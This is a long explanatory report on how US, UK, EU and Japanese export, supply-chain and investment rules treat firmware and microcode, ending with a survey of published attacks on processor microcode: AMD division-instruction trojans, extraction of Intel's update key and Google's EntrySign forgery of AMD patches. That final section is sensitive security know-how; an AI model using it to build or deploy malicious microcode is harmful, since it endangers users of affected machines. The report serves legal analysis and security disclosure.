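
In August 2026, the glossary of the American regulations, BIS's *Part 772*, defined software as one or more "programs" or "microprograms" fixed in a tangible medium. A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. Programs include source code and object code in any programming language, so the British question of whether C is "low-level" does not arise.

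A microprogram is "a sequence of elementary instructions, maintained in a special storage", which begins to run when its "reference instruction" enters an instruction register. The EU and UK lists use nearly the same words. The definition sounds dated but still describes the built-in microcode of a modern processor quite well. A microcode patch on a manufacturer's website fits the definition less well, because nobody has yet loaded it into special storage, but it probably still counts as a program in convertible form.

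BIS does not define firmware. It is best classified as software, because it is a sequence of instructions that a computer executes and none of the other four groups on the control list fits it better. A lawyer could argue, though weakly, that firmware is not software because BIS's definitions of "equipment" and "system" list the two separately among the things that can work together to perform a function.

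### Installed, sent separately or explained

Code can leave a country inside a chip, as a file or as knowledge, and its legal position changes with the route.

The nearest guidance on installed code is in BIS's *Part 770*, a set of official interpretations. Its first example is a ball bearing, which has its own entry on the list but "loses its identity as a bearing" once someone builds it into a machine. The exporter then needs a licence only if the machine does. A similar interpretation covers the ordinary parts of any assembled machine, provided that nobody installed them to evade a licence requirement. BIS wrote these interpretations about physical parts, but its definition of equipment includes the firmware that works with them, so the same approach probably applies to firmware in a chip's flash memory. The approach is easier to apply to built-in microcode, because nobody can remove it.

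Encryption software is an exception because BIS determines its status separately, even when it comes inside a computer that would otherwise need no licence.

The difference between installed and separate code also matters when a foreign company uses American firmware. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a server and adds firmware from an American supplier. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the server generally falls under US controls if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran. Lightly controlled firmware can be included in this calculation if the company "bundles" it with the server, meaning that the two travel together and the firmware is configured for that server. American firmware sent on its own stays under US rules however little it is worth. An update sent six months later can therefore fall under US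 rules even if the server and its original firmware do not. Most items under US rules, however, need no licence for most buyers.

Sharing source code can count as an export even if the code never leaves the country. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its California office, US law treats this as an export to China. Object code is exempt from that rule, presumably because someone who reads it learns much less.

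A technology entry, which controls design knowledge, usually covers only what is "required", which BIS defines as the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Three production methods can get it to 399 MHz and two more take it past the threshold, so only those two are "required". By the same reasoning, notes on how firmware adjusts voltage and clock speed to keep an AI processor at full performance might count as controlled technology, while notes on how it reads the processor's serial number would not.

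### Code that only runs a finished chip

The main software entries differ in the stage of a product's life that they cover:

| Entry | Software it covers |
|---|---|
| 3D001 | Software for the development or production of listed chips and chip-making equipment, including AI processors |
| 3D002 | Software for the use of certain chip-making equipment |
| 4D001 | Software for the development or production of listed computers and some listed software |
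| 4D090 | Software for the development or production of AI computers under 4A090 |
| 5D002 | Software for the development, production or use of listed encryption products, and software that does the work of such a product |

BIS defines development as everything before serial production, including design and prototype testing. Production covers the stages from product engineering through assembly to inspection and quality assurance. Code that engineers load onto a prototype to find design faults would fall under development, and a program that tests every chip on the factory line would fall under production. Boot firmware runs after both stages have ended, so it belongs to use, which BIS defines separately as operation, installation, maintenance and repair.

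Read in their ordinary sense, 3D001, 4D001 and 4D090 leave out code that only runs a finished chip. The neighbouring entries support this reading. 3D002 includes the word "use" to control software that operates a chip-making machine, and 3D991, the American entry for software relating to some less advanced electronics, includes it too. It would be odd to read "use" into 3D001, where it is absent. The reading also has an odd result, since the lists cover operating software for an ordinary chip but not for an advanced one.

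BIS considers software "specially designed" if it is for use in or with a listed product, unless one of several exclusions applies. Firmware for an AI processor easily meets the first part of that test, but this is not enough for 3D001, which requires that the software be specially designed for development or production. Under the exclusions, firmware may not count as specially designed if its maker has long used it on both a controlled processor and a slower, uncontrolled model. Some exclusions apply only if the maker has documents from the time of development to prove what it intended.

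The purpose of a file may depend on who receives it. A cloud company uses firmware to run processors it has already bought. A server manufacturer might need the same file to assemble and test AI computers, which BIS would count as production. The manufacturer's copy is therefore closer to falling under 4D090, although the manufacturer could argue that the chip maker designed the file for running processors and that factory use is incidental.

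The encryption entry, 5D002, is broader because it covers use. It also covers software that performs the functions of a listed encryption product, so firmware that encrypts an AI processor's memory, or data passing between processors, may fall under it. Firmware that only verifies signatures at start-up would normally fall outside the encryption entries, because they mainly concern keeping data secret, and BIS defines checking the origin or content of a message as authentication.

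Even software under 5D002 often needs no individual licence, because licence exception ENC allows many sales of encryption products to commercial customers, in some cases after the maker has submitted the product to BIS for classification. BIS has also added paragraphs marked with a z to several encryption entries. These keep a powerful AI processor under the stricter AI chip rules even if its encryption features would place it elsewhere. Some z paragraphs cover software, so the maker of an AI processor cannot rely on 3D001 alone to decide whether its firmware needs a licence.

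### Operating software, bug fixes and published code

The gap in the chip entries matters less because the rules already allow exporters to send much of this code. Section 740.13 of the regulations contains a licence exception for software that operates lawfully exported equipment. Exporters may send this software anywhere the equipment has lawfully gone, provided the software is object code and the minimum necessary to run the equipment.

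The same section permits updates that correct errors in software the exporter has already lawfully sent. Such an update may go only to the customer who received the original, and it must not enhance the original's capabilities. A fix like AMD's for the RDSEED instruction would easily meet the second condition, but a firmware release that let a processor run a new kind of calculation would fail it, even if the release also corrected errors.

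BIS names both provisions among the few ways to send technology or software related to exported equipment to a group of countries that includes China without a licence. A licence for such technology or software covers only what is written on the licence. When BIS withdrew most licence exceptions for AI chips in October 2022, it kept these two.

The Wassenaar, EU and UK lists reach a similar result through a general note at the front of each list. The note exempts the minimum object code that a buyer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has authorised. It does not exempt encryption software, which has separate rules.

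Published software falls outside the American regulations. Software counts as published only if it is available to the public without restrictions on redistribution, so a free download does not qualify if its licence forbids sharing copies. The firmware source code from coreboot and TianoCore should qualify, and Intel's public microcode files probably should too. The EU and UK lists have a similar exclusion for software "in the public domain", which in export law can include copyrighted software.

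Encryption also complicates this rule. BIS explains that a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, but the same code on a disk is. Object code for published encryption software is exempt if the matching source code meets certain conditions on public availability. Open-source firmware often includes encryption to download files securely, so its publishers have to meet those conditions.

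The exclusion applies to the software itself, regardless of who downloads it. So a company that the United States has cut off from nearly all American goods may still download published microcode.

### Keys that unlock and keys that sign

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) specifies how to classify software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program or a piece of hardware, or renew the right to use it. A key now has the same classification as the software it unlocks. A key that unlocks hardware is classified under the corresponding software entry. In BIS's example, a key for encryption hardware classified under 5A992 belongs under 5D992. The rule was aimed in part at programs used to design advanced chips. A Chinese customer might already have such a program and need only a new key to keep using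 it.

If the hardware needs a licence for a certain buyer, the key that unlocks it needs the same level of permission, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade rules. This makes the treatment of firmware look inconsistent. A code that unlocks an AI processor needs the same permission as the processor, but firmware that the processor needs in order to start may fall outside 3D001 altogether, even though the chip is unusable if either is missing.

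A signing key is not a software key in this sense, because makers use it to approve code and never give it to ordinary customers. Another American rule concerns "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys that open encrypted software. A key that decrypts microcode patches could count as access information, but a signing key does not decrypt them.

A signing key perhaps fits better under technology. If a chip accepts only signed patches, the key is information needed to produce a working patch. Whether the key needs a licence would then depend on whether a technology entry covers that patch, and the main chip entries concern knowledge for developing or producing chips. On this reading, a maker could hand over the key without any entry clearly covering it, though few makers would want to. If the recipient is on a government blacklist, the classification hardly matters.

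### Foreign-made items and listed companies

The US Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Each entry states which items need a licence. For most listed companies, that is every item subject to the regulations, including goods and software not on the Commerce Control List. Licence exceptions are generally unavailable unless the entry allows them. The narrow wording of 3D001 therefore makes no difference for these companies, because even keyboard firmware would need a licence.

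American-made software stays under US export rules wherever it goes. A Chinese distributor that lawfully receives firmware from an American chip maker needs US permission to pass it on to a company on the US Entity List, unless the firmware is published.

The foreign direct product rules extend US control to certain items made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Each rule applies to a particular combination of products, destinations, users or uses. An AI processor made in a Taiwanese factory can fall under these rules even if it contains no American parts, because the factory depends on American equipment and design software. Firmware installed in the processor would normally be subject to the same controls.

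For some companies on the Entity List, a numbered footnote means that an additional direct product rule applies. BIS introduced footnote 5 in December 2024 for organisations involved in China's advanced chip industry, and its rule mainly covers chip-making equipment. Footnote 1, which BIS created for Huawei, covers a wider range of foreign-made items.

Firmware written abroad is harder to classify. BIS defines a direct product as the immediate product of using technology or software. Under a literal reading, an engineer in India who compiles firmware with an American compiler has made a direct product of American software. But each direct product rule also specifies which American software triggers it, and an ordinary compiler is usually not on the list. Firmware built with controlled American chip-design tools would be more likely to qualify. Even if no direct product rule applies, firmware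 that includes a large amount of controlled American source code may fall under US rules through the 25 per cent test for mixed software.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, US controls have also covered chips that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

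A data centre reaches the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H200 processors, based on Nvidia's published speed for the chip. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

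Both parts of the rule cover software. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control on data centres covers the listed chips and computers, related encryption products and "associated software and technology", and the requirement for the five countries also includes related software. If that means software under entries such as 3D001 and 4D090, the rule covers code for designing and building AI hardware. Firmware that only runs the hardware would be covered only if it fell under an encryption entry.

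The rule could affect firmware updates indirectly. Morrison Foerster points out that the licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, even if the present owner took no part in the original sale. American law separately forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported or transferred illegally. A chip maker that knew a data centre was breaking the rule would therefore take a risk by sending it even a simple bug fix.

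The same rule abolished 4E091, the entry for AI model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS had classified weights as technology, although buyers receive them as a computer file, just as they do firmware. An item's form does not always decide its group, and BIS could create an entry for firmware.

### One processor, two buyers

An American company that makes an AI processor about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 would need a licence to sell a thousand of them to an online retailer in Shanghai, even if the retailer is not on the Entity List, because the processors fall under 3A090. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that the requirement covers companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery.

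Until January 2026, BIS reviewed license applications for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips with a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed this to a case-by-case review. One condition published in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of the product that the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. Another requires the buyer to screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

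If BIS approves the sale, the firmware in the processors' flash memory can go with them as part of the equipment. The maker still has to check the encryption entries and would be wise to mention any unusual software in the application.

Three months later, the maker finds that the processors sometimes return wrong results and writes a firmware fix. It can send the fix to the retailer in object code without a new licence, because the fix only corrects an error and goes to the original customer. If the retailer has lawfully resold some of the processors to a university, the maker cannot send the fix there on the same basis, because the university is not the original customer. It would have to rely instead on the provision for operating software and show that the new version is the minimum the processors need.

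An update that makes the processors 10 per cent faster is harder to classify. It enhances the original software and is not strictly necessary to run the hardware, so neither provision fits. The maker's lawyer might argue that no licence is needed because 3D001 does not cover firmware for finished chips. BIS could answer that the licence for the processors did not authorise the new software, and that the few permitted ways to export related software do not cover improvements. A careful maker would ask BIS for a classification before exporting the update.

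The retailer then asks for the source code so its engineers can adapt the firmware. The operating-software provision covers only object code, and adapting the firmware is not a bug fix. If the source code or its comments reveal how the processor reaches its controlled performance, the maker needs a technology licence. A stripped-down version might not need one, but the maker could not safely assume that.

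Now suppose the buyer is a company on the Entity List whose entry covers all items:

| What the maker sends | Retailer not on the list | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with firmware installed | Licence for the processor; possible since January 2026 | Licence; refusal likely |
| Bug fix in object code | Usually no new licence | Licence |
| Update that adds performance | Uncertain; ask BIS | Licence |
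| Unpublished source code | Licence if it reveals controlled design knowledge; otherwise uncertain | Licence |
| Published firmware | Outside the regulations, subject to the encryption conditions | The same |

The case-by-case policy would not help the listed company, because it excludes sales that the controls on particular users prohibit. The two buyers differ most on the bug fix, which a listed company may need a licence to receive even if it bought the processors lawfully before BIS listed it. Huawei's customers faced this problem after 2019.

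### Reasons for controlling the code, and the trouble with copies

One reason to control low-level code along with hardware is that the code contains design knowledge. Firmware source code can show the order in which a processor's parts must start, the addresses of its internal controls and the faults its designers had to work around. A competitor could use this information to build a compatible processor or avoid the same mistakes. American officials had related worries about AMD's joint venture in China.

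This argument is much stronger for source code than for object code, because even unencrypted object code takes skill and time to interpret. The provision for operating software makes the same distinction, since it gives lawful customers what they need to run their hardware without the source code.

The second reason is that some chips do not work without the code. Recent Nvidia processors depend on firmware that the driver loads at start-up, so a smuggled processor is worth little to a buyer who cannot get the firmware. BIS reasoned similarly when it said its clarification on software keys would help prevent unauthorised access to controlled software and hardware. The argument does not apply to built-in microcode, which is already in the chip when it leaves the factory.

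One objection to controlling firmware exports is that files are easy to copy. A processor's microcode can take up less space than a photograph, so it is harder for a customs officer to find than a pallet of processors. Firmware for a particular model usually works on every chip of that model, so one lawful customer can supply any number of unlawful ones. If the maker has published the file, people can get it without breaking the rules.

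This seriously weakens the case for controlling object code that thousands of customers already have. It weakens the case for controlling unpublished source code much less, because only a few people may have access to it and the maker can keep records of who they are. It also does little to weaken the case for controlling future updates. Nobody can copy a fix that the maker has not yet written, and customers who write their own cannot install it without the maker's key if the chip checks signatures properly.

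## Which other investment and supply rules name firmware, and which leave it out?

British investment law and export controls are both meant to stop low-level control code, or knowledge of it, from reaching the wrong people. A US rule on connected vehicles instead keeps Chinese and Russian software out of American cars, and it mentions firmware mainly to exempt it.

### What the connected vehicles rule bans

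*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 17 March 2025. BIS also writes the US export controls, but it issued this rule under a separate power, a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, pointed out in its comments on the draft that BIS had never before used that order to ban a whole class of transactions.

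The rule covers two systems in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, which in practice means passenger cars. The connectivity system handles two-way radio communication above 450 megahertz, including mobile networks, wifi and Bluetooth. The automated driving system can do all the driving in at least some conditions. BIS had considered six systems in March 2024, including battery management and driver assistance. It dropped the others after commenters urged it to focus on the most serious risks.

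BIS fears that Chinese or Russian authorities could order a supplier to hand over data from cars or interfere with the cars remotely. One commenter called these threats hypothetical because both countries have reason to avoid the conflict that an attack might cause. BIS agreed that many of the risks lie in the future but said it wanted to act before anyone could exploit them.

Carmakers may not knowingly import or sell cars containing "covered software" from a company with Chinese or Russian links, and importers may not bring in connectivity hardware from such a company. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars with these systems, wherever the parts come from. The software ban starts with model year 2027, according to *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The hardware ban starts with model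 year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year.

Covered software includes applications, operating systems and middleware, which connects applications to operating systems or gives them access to hardware. The software must also be "executed by the primary processing unit" of one of the two systems. Firmware, which BIS describes as "software specifically programmed for a hardware device" whose main purpose is "directly controlling, configuring, and communicating with" the device, is exempt.

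This definition is better than the British reference to a "low-level language" because it depends on what the code does rather than the language it is written in. Read literally, it also covers most drivers, but BIS treats them as middleware. In one of its examples, an American company licenses a driver from a Chinese vendor so that applications can use the car's connectivity hardware, and the ban applies. In another, a company buys a chip for the car's internal network. Code in the chip's permanent memory sends and receives electrical signals, and BIS classes that code as firmware. The British government, by contrast, gives both drivers and root-of-trust firmware as examples of low-level code.

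BIS accepts that there is no sharp boundary between applications, middleware and firmware. A company that is unsure should look at how the industry usually classifies the code and which processor runs it. Code that runs on a small peripheral microcontroller is unlikely to count as application software.

A mobile modem is harder to classify. It usually has its own processor, which may run a small real-time operating system. BIS gives a real-time operating system as an example of covered system software, but the modem's code also exists to control one piece of hardware. The Alliance had asked BIS to define the primary processing unit as a processor set up to run an operating system. BIS declined, saying the term was generally understood, but explained that it meant the central or graphics processor that runs both the applications and their operating system. That probably makes the modem's internal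 code firmware, but a carmaker with a lot of money at stake would want BIS to confirm it.

### Why BIS left firmware out

BIS had included the firmware exemption in its September 2024 draft, so carmakers did not have to win it. Commenters wanted BIS to define firmware and to extend the exemption to all embedded software, including middleware and system software. They argued that nobody could separate such software from the hardware, and that many companies could not replace it within a year. Two commenters wanted the ban to cover only applications.

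BIS added a description of firmware but refused the wider exemptions, reasoning that an application cannot run securely if the operating system or middleware beneath it is compromised. The same reasoning applies to firmware, and BIS acknowledges similar security risks at that level. Elsewhere in the same document, it warns that someone who tampers with firmware in the supply chain could install a backdoor that gives them control of the connectivity system.

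BIS exempted firmware because suppliers often design it together with the hardware and ship the two together. It concluded that a ban on firmware would therefore be "tantamount to a hardware prohibition". For a modem this is probably right, since the maker normally supplies the firmware and the modem does not work without it. Including firmware in covered software would also, in effect, have forced carmakers to give up Chinese modems by model year 2027, three years earlier than the hardware ban requires.

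The argument is weaker for a microcontroller that accepts code from anyone. A carmaker could keep the Chinese chip and have an American company write the firmware, so a firmware ban would not ban the chip itself. The ban would still be hard to enforce, because someone would have to find out who wrote the code in each of a car's many small controllers.

BIS did impose that kind of work for covered software. A carmaker must certify that it has investigated its suppliers and ensure there are records of the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the code. BIS also refused to allow a small percentage of Chinese code. It argued that companies could dilute the share by adding harmless code, and that nobody could agree whether to measure the share in bits, lines or libraries. Its export controls do use a percentage, but of a product's value, which is easier to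 calculate.

Open-source software is also exempt, unless a company has modified it for its own purposes and kept the result private. BIS did not want to judge individual contributors to open-source projects, and relies on anyone being able to inspect the code. Software components from before 17 March 2026, even Chinese ones, are exempt too, provided that no company linked to a foreign adversary maintains or alters them after that date.

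### Where the hardware ban reaches firmware

From model year 2030, the hardware ban keeps out much of the firmware that the software ban does not cover. The hardware ban applies to "software-enabled or programmable components" that directly enable radio communication, such as modems, microcontrollers and systems on a chip. Blocking imports of a Chinese modem also blocks the firmware inside it.

The ban does not cover hardware for automated driving, so neither ban applies to the firmware in a Chinese lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light. BIS recognised that lidar poses a security risk. But it found that sensors and driving computers vary widely between carmakers and rarely have their own external connection, and decided that regulating them would cost too much for the reduction in risk.

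The hardware ban also leaves out some chips close to the radio. BIS published more FAQs in July 2025, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule* lists memory chips, Ethernet chips and chips for the car's internal network among the parts that do not count as connectivity hardware. A Chinese supplier can apparently keep supplying these chips with their firmware.

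Suppose a South Korean company makes a modem and hires a Chinese contractor to write the firmware. The software ban does not apply, because it exempts firmware. The hardware ban applies only if a company with Chinese or Russian links "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied" the modem. One could argue that whoever writes the firmware helps to develop the modem, which is useless without it. The importer could answer that the rule treats firmware as a kind of software and deliberately exempts it. The current text in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR, *ICTS Supply Chain*, 2025) does not settle the question. A careful importer would ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which BIS aims to give within 60 days.

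The rule leaves a larger gap for updates. The bans apply to importing hardware and to importing or selling new cars, so they do not seem to prevent a Chinese modem maker from sending new firmware to cars that Americans already own. A car from model year 2029 could lawfully contain a Chinese modem and depend on the modem's maker for firmware for another fifteen years. If the danger is that the maker can change code after the sale, much of it will remain until the older cars wear out.

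Under the rule, a supplier counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters in China, or if Chinese owners can direct it through a majority stake, a dominant minority stake, board seats or a contract. An independent German supplier can employ Chinese citizens without its software counting as Chinese. Under export controls, by contrast, an engineer's nationality can matter.

### Changes in 2026

The firmware exemption had not changed by July 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had adjusted the permissions that let companies make some otherwise banned transactions. Its *General Authorizations* list includes one for limited uses, which BIS amended on 18 June, and another for temporary imports, which it amended in November 2025. Companies under Chinese or Russian control cannot use these permissions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* reports that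 BIS also created a registry for approved suppliers in June.

The software ban is causing problems for carmakers even though it doesn't cover firmware. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked the Commerce Department in June for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. Other carmakers were also seeking permission for models that American dealers had sold for years.

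The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 29 April, would ban Chinese cars, put much of the rule into law, and extend it to North Korea and Iran. The bill's original definition of covered software did not exempt firmware, but it still covered only code run by the primary processor. Under that definition, the ban would probably cover the start-up firmware of a car's main communications chip, but it would still not cover firmware on a peripheral microcontroller. The bill would also count some battery electronics and safety equipment as restricted hardware, and would let the Commerce Department prohibit particular transactions, including software updates, that it considered too dangerous.

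An identical bill followed in the House on 11 May (Akin Gump, *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*, 2026). A Senate committee approved the Senate version with two amendments on 22 July (Automotive Service Association, *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act*, 2026). The sponsors announced a deal between the two chambers on 3 December (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed the bill by 4 December (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026), so the wording on software could still change.

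### American screening of foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, screens foreign purchases of American companies. Its regulations have no entry for firmware but refer to "critical technologies", which they define largely through export-control lists. A foreign buyer may have to notify CFIUS before completing a deal if the target develops or makes a critical technology that would need a licence for export to the buyer.

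The gaps in the export lists therefore carry over into investment law. A Chinese buyer of a company that designs advanced AI processors would normally have to file, because the processors need a licence to go to China. If the company only writes firmware for ordinary microcontrollers, the buyer usually would not have to file. A company that writes firmware for someone else's AI processor falls between these cases. Its code may fall outside the main chip entries, but its technical notes on the chip could still count as a critical technology.

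CFIUS can also examine deals that nobody has to report. It can review any foreign takeover of an American business, and smaller stakes in a company with critical technologies if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. An investor with 5 per cent of the shares and access to the firmware source code might therefore attract more attention than one with 15 per cent and no access. British reporting thresholds, which are mostly based on shares and votes, do not make this distinction.

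### American money in Chinese chip companies

Since January 2025, Treasury regulations known as Part 850 have restricted American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau. Americans may not invest in companies that design the most advanced chips, and must report investments in companies that design other chips. The regulations also cover chip fabrication, packaging, some manufacturing equipment and chip design software.

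Firmware is not on the list. An American fund could apparently invest in a Chinese company that writes boot firmware, as long as the company did no listed work. But most processor makers write their own firmware, and the regulations would cover them because of their chips. Microcode built into the chip more plausibly counts as chip design than firmware does.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gives these restrictions a statutory basis and extends them to more countries and to technologies such as hypersonic weapons. Its semiconductor provisions still cover chips, design software and manufacturing but have no separate category for firmware. Congress gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations.

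The omission makes sense if the purpose is to keep American money and expertise away from the hardest parts of chipmaking, since a small firmware company needs far less capital than a chip factory. The omission makes less sense if Chinese designers can already produce a capable processor and mainly need help with the code that makes it usable.

### Japan and the European Union

Japan names this kind of code more plainly than the United States does. In 2019 it added several software industries, including embedded software, to the list of businesses for which the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires foreign investors to notify the government in advance. Embedded software means programs built into equipment, a very broad category that includes code for cars, phones and household appliances. A company that writes boot firmware entirely in C would belong to this industry, so Japan avoids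 the British difficulty over programming languages.

Japan's duty to give notice can apply to a 1 per cent holding in a listed company or any holding in an unlisted one, but many investors are exempt if they stay off the board, do not propose selling or closing the sensitive business, and do not seek access to its non-public technology. These conditions suit firmware well, because an investor who only wants a financial return does not need to see the source code. The exemptions are narrower or unavailable for the most sensitive businesses.

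The European Union has left most decisions about foreign investment to its member states. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that requires every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including purchases through an EU subsidiary that a foreign investor controls. These fields include semiconductors and dual-use items, which the EU defines through its export-control list. The European Commission's original proposal of January 2024 mentioned microelectronics and processors, but not firmware. A European company that writes only firmware would therefore be covered mainly if its code were on the export list or if national law went further.

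The table compares the rules, including Schedule 6 of the British regulations:

| Rule | What it names | What triggers it | Whose nationality matters | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Schedule 6 | Processors and code in a "low-level language" | Buying control of a company | Nobody's; British buyers must report too | In, with doubts about code in C |
| US connected vehicles rule | Software and connectivity hardware in cars | Importing parts; importing or selling cars | The supplier's or carmaker's: Chinese or Russian | Out; the hardware ban reaches some of it |
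| US inbound screening | Critical technologies, largely from export lists | A takeover, or a smaller stake with access or influence | The investor's: any foreign country, with some exceptions | Indirectly |
| US outbound rules (Part 850) | Chip design, production and design software | An American investment | The investor's and the target's: American money, Chinese company | Out, unless the company also does listed work |
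| Japan | Embedded software as an industry | Buying shares, sometimes as little as 1 per cent | The investor's: any foreign country | In |
| EU, revised regulation | Dual-use items and semiconductors, among others | An investment that gives influence over a company | The investor's: any country outside the EU | Indirectly |

### Guarding knowledge and inspecting products

These differences largely follow from what each government wants to prevent. An investment rule such as Schedule 6 protects a domestic company's knowledge and its power to change code. Officials review one company at one point in time. That company knows which code it has written, who holds the signing keys and which customers receive its updates, and it can give officials the source code if they ask. Naming firmware in the rule therefore makes each review only slightly harder, although it may lead to more reviews.

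The connected vehicles rule has to work for millions of products. A carmaker buys a communications unit from one supplier, which buys a modem from another, and the modem maker may have licensed part of its firmware from yet another company. Often none of the companies further along the chain has the source code. An importer can usually find out who made a chip, but may struggle to find out who wrote each program inside it. This is a good reason for BIS to regulate the chip, but it doesn't show that the firmware is harmless.

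Investment and supply rules also treat transfers of code in opposite ways. British ministers worry about a foreign buyer acquiring a British company's source code and keys. BIS hoped that American carmakers would use the delay before its software ban to acquire the rights to foreign code and take over its maintenance. Some commenters wanted a formal process for carmakers to buy a Chinese supplier's software outright and treat it as their own. BIS agreed only to consider such purchases case by case. This caution is reasonable, because a carmaker that owned the copyright but still relied on the Chinese team for every fix would have gained little control.

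A Chinese company that tried to buy an American modem maker could face a long CFIUS review, in part because it would acquire the maker's modem firmware. The same company could still write the firmware for its own modems in American cars up to model year 2029.

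## What could someone who controls the code do to a processor?

Someone who controls a processor's low-level code could change what the processor computes, hide from the operating system or stop the machine from working. Researchers have altered the behaviour of AMD and Intel processors, and spies have put malware into the start-up process of diplomats' computers. Attackers have also exploited a flaw in server controllers that could, at worst, let them keep a whole data centre offline.

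Investment rules control ownership, but nearly all of these people got in through a flaw, without owning the company that made the code.

### A division that goes wrong on command

Koppe and colleagues used their patches for AMD's unprotected K8 and K10 processors to test what malicious microcode could do. To work out the microcode's encoding, they had loaded small experimental patches and watched how the processor's registers and memory changed. They had also stripped a chip layer by layer and photographed its microcode memory with an electron microscope. Their tools could eventually interpret about 40 per cent of the instructions in AMD's own patches, which was enough to write new patches.

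Koppe and colleagues used one of their microcode patches to hide a trojan in the division instruction. Division works normally unless the two numbers match a pair that the attacker has chosen. If they do, the processor skips a byte and reads the rest of the program from the wrong place. Because x86 instructions vary in length, the processor then decodes the same bytes as different instructions, so the attacker can hide commands inside what look like ordinary numbers. The researchers triggered the trojan from a web page in Firefox, which turns a page's JavaScript into machine code. An attacker would need privileged access to install the patch, but could then trigger the trojan when someone using the computer visits a malicious web page.

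Another patch attacked encryption. Two computers can agree on a secret key by each combining its own private number with a public number from the other. The software library libsodium always takes the same time to do this, because variations would reveal information about the private number. On 32-bit machines, its calculation uses a microcoded shift instruction. Koppe and colleagues changed that instruction so that certain inputs produced a slightly wrong result, and described a variant that caused a delay instead. Cryptographers already knew how to recover a private key from such errors or delays. Because the change was in the processor's microcode, a programmer could not have found it by checking libsodium's source code.

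Koppe and colleagues' method could alter only microcoded instructions, not the simple ones that the decoder's wiring handles. Their patches affected every program on the machine, and malicious microcode has to be written for particular hardware. They doubted that ordinary attackers would use malicious microcode, since anyone with system privileges has easier methods that last longer and are harder to spot. They considered intelligence agencies and untrustworthy chip factories more realistic sources of it.

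### Reading Intel's updates

Three years after that work first appeared, Goodin (2020) reported in *In a first, researchers extract secret key* that researchers had obtained the key that encrypts microcode updates for some Intel chips. The chips were Celerons, Pentiums and Atoms based on Goldmont, the low-power core that Mosier and colleagues later studied.

The researchers, Maxim Goryachy, Mark Ermolov and Dmitry Sklyarov, used an earlier flaw to enter a debugging mode meant for Intel's engineers, according to Techzine. There they found the memory that holds the microsequencer's code, and they found the key by analysing that code. Intel had already patched the flaw, but anyone could return a chip to the older, vulnerable firmware.

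With the key, outsiders can decrypt an update, see which fault it repairs and attack machines that have not installed it. Goodin added that they might also be able to load their own microcode. The key alone should not be enough for that, because Intel also signs its updates. But Goryachy said that people could now "execute your microcode inside" an Intel processor for the first time, presumably through the debugging mode. He called the security impact "quite difficult to assess", according to Packet Storm's *Researchers Extract Secret Key Used To Encrypt Intel CPU Code*.

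### Patches that AMD never signed

Google's researchers defeated a signature check on AMD's Zen processors. The flaw, which they called EntrySign, came from AMD's use of a function called CMAC to compute fingerprints. CMAC is safe for this purpose only while its key stays secret. Every chip must contain that key to do the check, so a leak from one chip exposes all the others that share it.

The researchers noticed that the secret key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4, according to their account, which Solar Designer quotes. They could therefore make a public key with the same fingerprint as AMD's, and write a new patch with the same fingerprint as one AMD had signed. They did not need AMD's private signing key, which never leaked.

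To demonstrate the flaw, Google published a patch that makes RDRAND, an instruction that supplies random numbers, return 4 every time. The patch also marks each result as failed, so correctly written software discards it. An attacker's patch would mark the results as successful, as the faulty RDSEED instruction did on Zen 5, and encryption keys generated from those numbers would be easy to guess.

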